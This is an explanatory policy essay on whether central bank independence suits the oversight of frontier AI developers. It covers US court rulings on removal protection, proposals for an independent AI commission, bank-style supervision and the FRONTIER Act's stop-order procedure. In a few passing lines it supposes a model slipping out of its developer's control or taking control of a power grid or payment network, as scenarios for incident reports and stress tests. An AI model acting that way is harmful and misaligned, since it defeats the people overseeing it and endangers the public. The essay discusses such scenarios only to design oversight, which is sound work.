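# Central bank independence as a model for overseeing frontier AI, and where the comparison fails

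## What central bank independence is and how it entered the debate on AI

Central bank independence is the legal and practical freedom of a central bank to use its tools without instructions from elected politicians, within a mandate set by law that defines its objective and powers. Most rich democracies now have independent central banks. Since 2024, some writers on AI policy have proposed all or part of this arrangement for overseeing frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI overseer would be a public or publicly supervised body with authority over these companies, and the question is how independent it should be of elected politicians.

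Central banks commonly do three jobs, and politicians leave them a different amount of freedom in each, so the answer depends a good deal on which job one considers.

### Interest rates, bank supervision and crisis lending

Monetary policy is the best known of the three. Commercial banks hold accounts at the central bank and use them to settle payments with one another. The central bank sets the interest rate on those accounts, which influences the rates that banks charge each other, companies and home buyers. Higher rates slow spending and, after a lag, inflation, while lower rates have the opposite effect. If the rate is already close to zero, the central bank can buy bonds in bulk to lower longer-term rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. In the United States, the 12-member Federal Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) makes these decisions.

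In bank supervision, by contrast, private banks make the loans and own the assets. The supervisor examines their books and tells them how much capital, meaning owners' money that can absorb losses, they must hold against each type of asset. Katz and Miran (2024) point out in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* that even the technical part of this work steers credit, because whoever decides how risky a city's bonds are compared with a company's also influences which of the two can borrow cheaply.

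A bank owes its depositors money on demand but has lent most of it out for years at a time, so it can fail if they all withdraw at once, even when its loans are good. In a crisis, a central bank can lend to it against those assets until the panic passes. *A primer on central bank independence* (Money and Banking, 2015) gives preventing panics as the original reason for creating the Fed, which was founded in 1913. The Fed has less freedom over crisis lending than over interest rates. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets it set up emergency programmes to buy or fund many kinds of debt, and over the past two decades it has done so for commercial paper, city bonds and small-business loans. Since the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, it has needed the Treasury secretary's permission to open a programme. Once a programme is running, the Fed sets the terms and prices, and the secretary cannot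 steer the credit to a particular part of the economy.

Wilkins (2026), who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, regards independence as essential for financial supervisors as well as for those who set interest rates. *Central Bank Independence* notes that monetary policy has a roughly measurable goal, and that inflation data arrive often enough for a central bank to explain a miss while it is happening. Financial stability has several goals at once, and success often means that a crisis never came. The losses from lax supervision can take years to appear, and in the meantime it is tempting to go easy on a weak bank, which is why Wilkins wants supervisors to be independent. Katz and Miran disagree. They treat supervision and crisis lending as political because both affect who gets credit, and they would hand them to new units of the Fed under presidential appointees.

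This dispute also applies to AI oversight. People who admire the Fed's independence usually mean its independence in setting interest rates, a tool the Fed operates itself. An AI overseer would inspect systems that private companies own and run, and a year without a disaster would be little evidence that it had done its job well. Its work would be closer to bank supervision, where the case for independence is less settled.

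### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), distinguish two kinds of independence. A central bank with goal independence sets its own final objectives and could decide, for instance, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A central bank with instrument independence chooses how to reach its objectives, whoever set them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had no goal independence, because its contract with the government described its goals precisely, but it chose its own methods. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind.

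Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to choose how to meet their goals but leave the goals themselves to others. Bringing inflation down faster means losing more output in the short run, and they saw no good reason to leave that trade-off to officials beyond political control. Germany's Bundesbank was then the most admired independent central bank, but they estimated that Germany lost 3.56 percent of GDP for every percentage point it took off inflation from 1981 to 1986, against 1.83 percent for the United States from 1980 to 1984. Across industrialised countries, output losses in recessions also tended to be larger where the central bank was more independent. These recessions were few and followed different shocks, and Debelle and Fischer also thought that countries with independent central banks did better on average. They concluded that a central bank can be *too* independent, and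 that it needs a clear mandate set from outside and officials who are accountable for meeting it.

Britain later adopted something close to this. In 1994 the Treasury still decided interest rates, but the Bank of England gained control of them in 1997. At a conference for the twentieth anniversary of that change, Debelle looked back on the earlier debate in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. The Treasury still sets the inflation target, so the Bank has instrument independence without goal independence. The Fed has more latitude. Congress gave it the aims of stable prices and full employment, without numerical targets or a rule for ranking them, and the Fed chose its own inflation target.

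For AI, setting the goal would mean deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits of the technology, such as the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Choosing the means would mean selecting the tests that a model must pass to stay under that limit. A proposal that hands both decisions to one commission would give it more independence than the Bank of England has.

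### What protects a central bank in practice

Central bank officials can lack the independence that the law grants them. Debelle and Fischer made this point about the indices economists used to rank central banks by independence, because most of these indices scored the wording of statutes. Other researchers measured independence by how often the governor changed, and found that high turnover went with higher inflation.

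Five protections do most of the work, and the Fed has each of them in some form. They are:

- **appointment and fixed terms.** The president nominates the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors and the Senate confirms them, for 14-year terms that begin at different times. One term ends every two years, so a president who serves four years fills two seats in the ordinary course, and more only if governors leave early.
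- **removal protection.** The president can dismiss a governor only "for cause".
- **its own income.** The Fed lives on interest from the government securities it holds, as Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, notes, and does not need Congress to vote it a budget. Economists call the income from issuing money seigniorage.
- **control of the tools.** A vote of the Open Market Committee on interest rates takes effect without approval from the president or the Treasury.
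- **a mandate in law.** Written aims give the Fed an answer when a president asks for something else, and they give Congress a standard to judge it by. Wilkins makes this part of the definition: the freedom comes paired with "hard accountability".

These protections depend on one another. A 14-year term does little to protect an official whom the president can remove at will, and secure tenure protects officials less if the legislature can stop paying their staff over a decision it dislikes.

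Removal protection is under the most strain. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to stop President Trump from dismissing Fed governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continues (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026). The same day it ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Fed (AP, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). In November a White House panel was still considering whether there was cause to remove Cook, and she refused to appear before it (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026).

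### The bodies that now test frontier models

The main American body that examines frontier models has almost none of this. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, according to NIST (2025). In September 2026 the president signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

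The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified tests of whether models could assist with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. CAISSI also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. Nothing on the list allows it to license a model or hold back a release.

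An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework through which developers can let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September.

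CAISSI's position inside the government is also weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials said anonymously that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had already relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three senior officials there. ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although NIST has released guidance from the centre, under its new name, on handling incidents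 during the training and evaluation of models.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does similar testing with much more money. It too relies on developers to let it examine their models, and it cannot forbid a release.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. The bill would give real authority over frontier developers to an intelligence agency that answers to the president, which is roughly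 the reverse of central bank independence.

### A template, a parts list and a model for companies

The most literal use of the comparison models a new public agency on the central bank. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy Summary* (Lumiere, 2026) proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission to certify frontier models. It would have its own funding and seven members with 14-year terms, the same number and term length as the Fed's board. The project's website, Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, adds Senate confirmation, staggered terms and removal only for cause, and describes the result as "One step beyond Federal Reserve independence". But certification has no counterpart in monetary policy. It looks more like licensing a bank, so the proposal would give a licensing body the protections of a monetary policymaker.

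Other proposals borrow single features of central banks. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator led by commissioners with staggered terms, Senate confirmation and a limit on how many may come from one party. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, as the model. Staggered terms are common in American agencies, so the case for a proposal that includes them does not depend on the Fed's record on inflation.

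Caputo applied the comparison to the internal governance of AI companies, using the Fed and the Federal Trade Commission as examples. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Caputo concluded that an independent board was not enough. OpenAI had a Preparedness Team that tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend action to the company's leadership and the board. But the chief executive appointed the group's members, who rotated every year, and no rule protected them from dismissal. The board therefore learned about risks from people chosen by the chief executive it was supposed to check. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments, that safety staff be protected from removal, and that the company set aside money for their work that did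 not depend on its growth. He did not think this could replace outside regulation.

Caputo's argument is more pressing now that companies have promised new internal bodies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By Caputo's reasoning, much will depend on who appoints the members of these bodies and who can dismiss them.

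The wider debate over a public overseer has four main positions. Supporters of the central bank design want an AI overseer with long fixed terms, protection from removal and its own income. Advocates of the supervisory model argue that because private firms hold the models, the overseer should resemble a bank examiner, with continuous access and the power to order corrections. Proponents of a self-regulatory organisation want the industry to pay for a body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Defenders of elected control argue that politicians whom voters can remove should make decisions this important.

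## The case for an AI overseer built like a central bank

Supporters of the central bank design worry mainly that people notice the costs of holding back a dangerous model before they see any benefit. The developer immediately loses revenue, its customers wait, and foreign rivals get a chance to catch up. The benefit is avoiding an accident that might have happened years later, under a different president. A politician facing an election therefore has a reason to allow the model's release, as does any official the politician can dismiss. Economists have a formal version of this argument, about promises that a government has reason to break once others have relied on them.

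Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Fed, extended the case for central bank independence to other fields in a 1997 essay, *Is Government Too Political?* He favored leaving interest rates to the Fed because the work is technical, its effects are slow to arrive, and the pain of bringing inflation down comes before the benefit. He argued that much of what governments do has the same features, and suggested tax policy as a candidate for similar treatment, with elected politicians still setting the broad goals.

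Frontier AI seems to suit independent oversight for the same reasons. Only specialists can judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the harm may take years to appear, and caution costs money now. But an AI overseer's results would be harder to judge than a central bank's results on inflation.

Supporters also care about trust. In Caputo's monetary example, a president who controlled the Fed could overheat the economy before every election. A president who controlled an AI overseer could rush through a friendly company's model or delay a critic's, and even a fair decision would look suspect. Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar point in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), writing that the Fed needs to appear independent as well as be independent. He cited Alexander Hamilton's 1790 warning that suspicion of political control would corrode a national bank's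 credit. He added that a governor who could lose the job over any alleged misstep would have that in mind when voting. A certificate that a model is safe would be open to the same doubts if the president could fire the people who signed it.

### Lumiere's commission, feature by feature

*A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026) turns this idea into a design for an agency, a Federal AI Safety Commission. It is the last of five proposals for Congress in the draft, which is dated 15 April and numbered 0.09. Fred Lumiere, a private individual who names no institution behind his plan, wants the commission to be immune to political manipulation and to outlast any administration.

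The commission would have seven seats with staggered fourteen-year terms, like the Fed's board. The number of seats a president fills depends on how often one falls vacant. That would happen every two years, as at the Fed, so a president would fill two seats in four years and four, a majority, in eight. If the first vacancy came a year after the inauguration, the fourth would come after seven years, and the president's appointees would hold a majority for the final year in office. Lumiere mistakenly claims that no single president could fill a majority of the seats, on the grounds that each term is longer than any two-term presidency.

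The flaw is easy to repair. To limit a two-term president to three of seven seats, four successive vacancies must span at least eight years. That means one vacancy every two years and eight months, and terms of nearly nineteen years. Nine members with eighteen-year terms would also work, because a two-term president would fill four of the nine seats.

Both fixes assume that everyone serves a full term, which Fed governors often don't. Lisa Cook, for example, joined the Fed's board in 2022 to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, and then received a full term of her own. The first appointments are also a problem, because the president in office when the commission opens would presumably nominate all seven members, and a successor could replace only two of them in a four-year term. Lumiere would allow no more than four members from one party. He also wants a nonpartisan appointment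 process that draws on technologists, security experts and civil society, but he does not say who would run it.

His rule on dismissal is stricter than the Fed's. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The law on Fed governors requires only "cause", and in *Cook* the Supreme Court refused to limit that word to a short list of this kind. A commissioner accused of misconduct that took place before they took office would therefore be harder to remove than a Fed governor facing the same accusation.

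The members would also elect their own chair, which Lumiere describes as a deliberate step beyond the Fed. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, the president by contrast picks the chair from among the members, and President Trump installed a new one on his first day back in office in 2025. A chair elected by the members would deny an incoming president that early influence over the agency's agenda.

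Fees on frontier developers, rather than congressional appropriations, would fund the commission. An inspector general reporting directly to Congress would be the main channel of accountability. Together, these rules are meant to leave the president and Congress with very little control over the commission between appointments. The most obvious objection to the design is this lack of control.

It is less clear what the commission would do with this freedom. It would review and certify frontier models before public release, watch for new capabilities and risks, and publish safety assessments. Lumiere suggests a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training for a separate duty to publish transparency reports, which the administering body could adjust as training becomes more efficient. But he does not say what standard a model must meet to be certified or what level of risk Congress regards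 as acceptable. The commission would have to decide both, so it would have goal independence as well as instrument independence, which is more than Blinder or Debelle and Fischer wanted.

The Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England cooperate through agreements between agencies, which, unlike treaties, do not need the Senate's consent. Lumiere wants the commission to use similar agreements to test models jointly with allied countries, accept each other's assessments, share data on large training runs and post liaison staff abroad. Long terms help because a foreign agency has more reason to share sensitive findings with officials who will still be in office after the next election.

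### Sunstein's more cautious version

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor and former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, wants an American AI agency just as urgently but is less sure that it should resemble the Fed. His paper *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) consists of sixteen short notes that he calls preliminary and tentative. He favours a commission of perhaps five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives than a single head. He sees a good argument in principle for making the commission independent, to reduce political pressure, but mentions unspecified counterarguments.

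Sunstein is firmest about giving his commission ordinary regulatory powers. It would investigate, require regular disclosures, write rules, impose civil penalties subject to court review, and issue emergency orders. He might also have it weigh the costs and benefits of its rules and, in some cases, consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director. He describes two of Lumiere's central features, company funding and the power to license models, as "not clear".

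Even a sympathetic expert supports independence without accepting every feature of a central bank. The consultations also work against independence. An official who must talk to the defence secretary before acting can still decide alone, but the administration gets an early chance to object. Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress has the constitutional authority to make the commission independent.

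### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

Lumiere designed his commission to fit the law as it stood in April 2026, and about eleven weeks later the law changed. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court read this to mean that presidents can dismiss executive officials at will. The Court made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the FTC, without alleging any of the causes the statute required. Humphrey died before the case was decided, but his estate won. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and that it exercised none of the president's executive power. Congress went on to create many more independent agencies.

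Humphrey was hardly a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), describes him as a former congressman who seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty and who had close ties to a timber industry that the FTC had investigated. Removal protection shields whoever holds the seat, so the case for it depends heavily on how good the appointments are.

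In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court refused to extend the exception to an agency with a single director. Multi-member commissions kept their protection, and Lumiere relied on that distinction when he chose a seven-member body.

*Slaughter* took the protection away from the FTC as well. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts treated three of the FTC's activities as executive power: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and ruling on their cases in-house, and suing them in federal court. More generally, he wrote that an agency uses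 executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that dozens of agencies have members with for-cause removal protection and that this long practice deserves weight. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a practice does not become constitutional by being common. He noted that Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law over fifty years before the Court struck the device down in 1983. The dispute extended beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* reports that members of at least eight agencies had gone to court over their removals.

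A commission that decides whether a company may release a model is directly enforcing a law against a private party. On Roberts's reasoning, its members would have to be removable at will. Sunstein's commission would have the same problem even if it never licensed anything, because it would make rules and impose penalties.

The ruling also makes it risky to pass Lumiere's plan. When the Supreme Court has struck down a removal rule, it has generally left the rest of the agency's statute in force. The commission could then keep its power over releases and its income from fees while losing the protection that justified them. A president could fire any member who refused to certify a favoured model, and Congress could not easily respond by cutting the budget. The limit on members from one party would help little, since it does not require anyone to fill an empty seat, and the firings of March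 2025 left the FTC with no Democrats. Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would come to control them, a question Congress can still consider before it legislates on AI.

### Why the Fed is different

Trump tried to fire Cook in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. In the ruling that lets her stay during her lawsuit, the Supreme Court held that before a governor is dismissed, the law entitles them to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Trump's social media post calling on Cook to resign did not meet these requirements. The Court also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

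This protection is limited. The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and Trump may try again with a proper procedure. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) concludes that presidents can still fire governors if they establish cause more carefully. An AI overseer with the Fed's legal position would face the same risk.

The Supreme Court based the Fed's exception mostly on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, so it set up the Bank of North America to put the power to create money out of its own reach. The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791 and the Second in 1816. Private shareholders chose the directors of the First Bank and 20 of the Second Bank's 25. In Roberts's account, the founding generation accepted that monetary policy should be free of political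 interference, and the Fed continues that tradition. The Fed's structure is also unusual, in that commercial banks own its twelve regional banks, whose representatives help set interest rates.

Justice Clarence Thomas found this history unconvincing. He wrote in dissent that the early banks had no governmental power, did not officially set monetary policy and did not lend to other banks in a crisis. He argued that the Fed's founders copied European central banks and added a new kind of regulatory board on top. Only Thomas said that the Fed's protection is unconstitutional. The other three dissenters objected to various parts of the ruling, including how much it settled at an early stage. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both *Slaughter* and *Cook*, so the Court's distinction between the Fed and other agencies currently depends on two justices.

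### Whether an AI body could claim the same ground

An AI overseer has no eighteenth-century precedent, so its best argument would be that the reasons for the Fed's exception matter more than the Fed's history. Roberts wrote that the Fed need not stay "trapped in amber" and that the principle behind the early banks matters most. Short-term temptation and public suspicion are problems for AI safety as well as for money. But they are also problems for nuclear licensing and drug approval, and in *Slaughter* the Supreme Court refused to let Congress protect officials from removal whenever it has a reasonable ground. An AI body would probably lose in court because the principle Roberts identified concerned monetary policy specifically.

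Congress might try to bring AI oversight under the exception by placing it inside the Fed, but a footnote in *Cook* makes that look unpromising. The Supreme Court says there that, in upholding the Fed's present powers, it does not suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and certifying AI models has little to do with setting interest rates.

A body that only finds facts has a better chance. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power, and it cited an earlier case under which some powers to investigate and inform count as helping Congress make laws. Congress could therefore split Lumiere's commission in two. Protected experts would test models, track risks and publish what they find, while an agency under the president would decide on releases. The president could still overrule the experts, but would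 find it hard to do so quietly.

This seems the most promising American version of the design, though it gives up a good deal. It is unclear whether protected experts could force a company to hand over a model, because the Court declined to define where executive power begins. If they could not, they would depend on companies granting access voluntarily, as the government's existing testing centre does. The Court also left open whether Congress may protect judges in specialised federal courts such as the Tax Court. A similar court for AI could hear companies' appeals against the regulator, but it could rule only on cases that someone brought.

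### A promise, an amendment or another country

Sunstein suggests that the president could soften the problem, without a change in the law, by announcing that he will dismiss commissioners only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still matter, presumably because breaking it would be embarrassing. The promise would protect the commission least in disputes that the president cared enough about to accept the embarrassment, which is when the commission would most need protection. It would not bind the next president either. Cook kept her seat because a court could hold the president to a statute, and a fired AI commissioner would have no statute to invoke.

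A constitutional amendment would remove the obstacle. Lumiere foresaw that one would become necessary if the Court ended removal protection for commissions, but said he was not proposing one. An amendment normally needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Even if one were ratified, frontier models would have changed a great deal by the time the first commissioners took office.

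This problem comes from the American Constitution, so other countries do not have it. The British Parliament can protect the head of an AI regulator by ordinary statute, although a later Parliament can repeal that statute. The European Central Bank's independence is harder to undo because it rests on a treaty that cannot be changed without the member states' agreement. A foreign overseer could set conditions for selling models in its own market, but it would have much less influence over what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train and use inside the United States.

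The Court's rule also leaves companies free to protect their own staff, so *Slaughter* does not affect Caputo's 2024 proposal for safety teams that the chief executive cannot easily dismiss. Caputo had already noticed that courts were turning against independent agencies because such agencies slow the executive down. He accepted that protected safety teams would also slow a company down and use money that might go into useful products. He thought the teams were still justified because a company's interest in profit can conflict with the public's interest in safety, whereas the executive branch is at least supposed to serve the public.

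It is doubtful that such protections would hold. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that an internal safety body will not last unless the company's basic structure includes a check on the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, is one attempt at such a check. OpenAI's nonprofit board was another, until it tried and failed to dismiss Altman. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024.

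## The case for copying bank supervision instead, because private firms hold the models

The Fed can carry out its own interest-rate decisions because it is a custodian, a body that itself holds and operates a powerful instrument. Protecting an AI commission's members from removal would not give the commission similar control, because private developers hold the frontier models. Advocates of copying bank supervision therefore want the overseer to be a supervisor, a body that continuously examines the private firms holding the instrument and can correct them.

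### An interest-rate decision and an order to stop a model

Base money is mostly banknotes and the balances that commercial banks keep at the central bank. The central bank creates those balances itself. If it buys a bond for $1 million, it pays by adding $1 million to the account of the seller's bank, without needing anyone's savings.

Suppose the Fed raises the interest rate it pays on the balances banks hold with it from 4 to 4.25 percent. Its officials look at inflation and employment figures, mostly from public statistics, then vote. The next day the Fed starts paying banks the higher rate. A bank that can earn 4.25 percent at the Fed has little reason to lend to another bank for less, so the rates banks charge each other rise almost immediately. The later effects depend on how fast banks choose to raise mortgage rates and whether households choose to borrow. The decision may be a mistake,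 but no bank can stop the Fed from carrying it out.

Stopping an AI model would involve many more people. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a detailed procedure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and an order would go through these steps:

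1. Someone discovers the danger. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident, such as losing control of a model, once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. The largest developers must also hire outside verifiers, who have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk. Either way, the government depends on information from inside the company.
2. The secretary makes a preliminary judgement that the risk is catastrophic and imminent. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Much of the technical evidence will again come from the developer.
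3. The developer gets notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to state its case, unless the secretary decides that there is no time.
4. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. It can cover release to customers, further training and use inside the company. The company's own staff have to carry it out, so this step depends on their cooperation and on someone being able to check what they did.
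5. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days. The secretary must then show adequate evidence for the order and reach a decision within 30 days. If both sides use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.
6. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new one. The developer can now challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.
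7. If the developer disobeys, the attorney general has to go back to court for an injunction or for civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order could face up to ten years in prison.

The civil penalties may not deter the largest companies, and the threat of prison probably matters more. One violation that continued for a year would cost at most $3.65 billion, and AP put Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion.

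A willing company might also find that it has no quick way to shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill from July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security would have the power to order any of these steps, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026).

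### Information, discretion and dedicated teams

Bank examiners face the same difficulties, since the banks hold the loans, the records and most of the expertise. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills describes their method as a combination of strong powers to gather information and wide discretion in using it. He argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal is important enough to justify the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks supervising frontier developers meets all three conditions.

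Bank supervisors can gather much more information than an annual audit would provide. They can read internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. The largest American banks send them reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Supervisors also ask open questions, such as how managers became comfortable with a decision. An AI supervisor might ask for test results, logs of what a model did and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked.

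These powers matter most for models that a company uses internally. A developer can use a new model to write code or conduct research for months before customers see it, and a test just before release would miss anything that went wrong in that time. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills expects supervisors to learn of new capabilities before the public does and to monitor how developers use their own systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a related case for frontier AI laws that cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

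Discretion means supervisors choose what to investigate and how strongly to respond. They might begin with private advice, then require changes to a model, delay its release and, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. Companies find it harder to prepare for an unpredictable question than for a fixed test. Discretion also suits a field in which written rules quickly go out of date and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Wills admits that officials could act arbitrarily, that companies may not know how to comply, and that supervisors who hold sensitive information become a target for hackers.

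Wills proposes that the legislature ban training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision. This would give supervisors leverage, because a company that refused to answer their questions could lose its right to train new models.

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a dedicated team of 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in all. Examiners who work on only one bank get to know its managers and systems and can notice when something changes. Similar teams for five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people, plus managers and shared specialists. That is feasible mainly because so few companies work at the frontier.

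Even a team of 20 cannot check every loan at a large bank. The Fed's examiners mostly assess whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks, and investigate particular loans or trades when they have doubts. An AI supervisor would have to work in a similar way, but the methods for measuring a model's dangers are much less mature than those banks use to assess loans. A developer could follow its process carefully and still miss a dangerous capability, so supervisors would need to repeat some of the developer's tests themselves.

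### Embedded evaluators and an AI supervision office

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for independent evaluators with permanent desks inside AI companies. According to Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, Amodei promised outside experts entry badges, computers and almost complete access to watch Anthropic's systems as they operate. He also urged governments to make the arrangement official and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Until governments do, evaluators will need the company's permission to stay, which is a problem when their findings are unwelcome to the company.

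Hughes wants Congress to create a public body, perhaps called the AI Supervision Office, with a team of technically skilled examiners at each frontier lab. The teams would start work while a model is still being designed and could compel a company to fix the problems they found. They would also run stress tests, modeled on the annual tests in which large banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. An AI company would have to show that its staff could override or switch off a system that had taken control of a power grid or a payment network. The company would not see the scenarios in advance, so it could not rehearse.

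Hughes acknowledges that bank supervisors have sometimes found weaknesses and failed to act on them effectively. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, and the Fed's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Access to information is of little use if examiners hesitate to act on it, and they may hesitate more after years of working alongside the people they examine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, therefore moves its lead examiners to another bank after at most five years. Hughes proposes three years for AI, because the technology changes faster. More frequent moves would make it harder for companies to win examiners over, but would also lose some of the knowledge that justifies dedicated teams.

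### Verifiers that the companies hire

The FRONTIER Act would provide continuous examination differently, by requiring "very large" developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer is "very large" if, over three years, it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate.

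Hughes objects that this falls short of public supervision because the companies choose and pay their own examiners. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling. As some safeguard, the bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models that verifier had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, and auditors working for Congress would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an injured person could rarely win damages from a careless one.

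The bill is also weak because it gives neither the verifier nor the government a general power to order improvements. A developer could legally ignore a verifier's advice unless the Commerce Department wrote rules that made the advice binding. The secretary could stop the model only if a catastrophe were imminent. A bank examiner can order corrections long before anyone fears that the bank will collapse.

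The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) praises the emergency power but objects that the government would have no investigators. The bill grants no subpoena power, and officials who received an incident report could not demand more documents. This criticism is slightly too strong for the top tier, which the institute puts at roughly five companies, because the government could order an extra assessment of them at any time and see the verifier's supporting materials. For every other developer, the government would depend mostly on what the company or its auditor chose to report.

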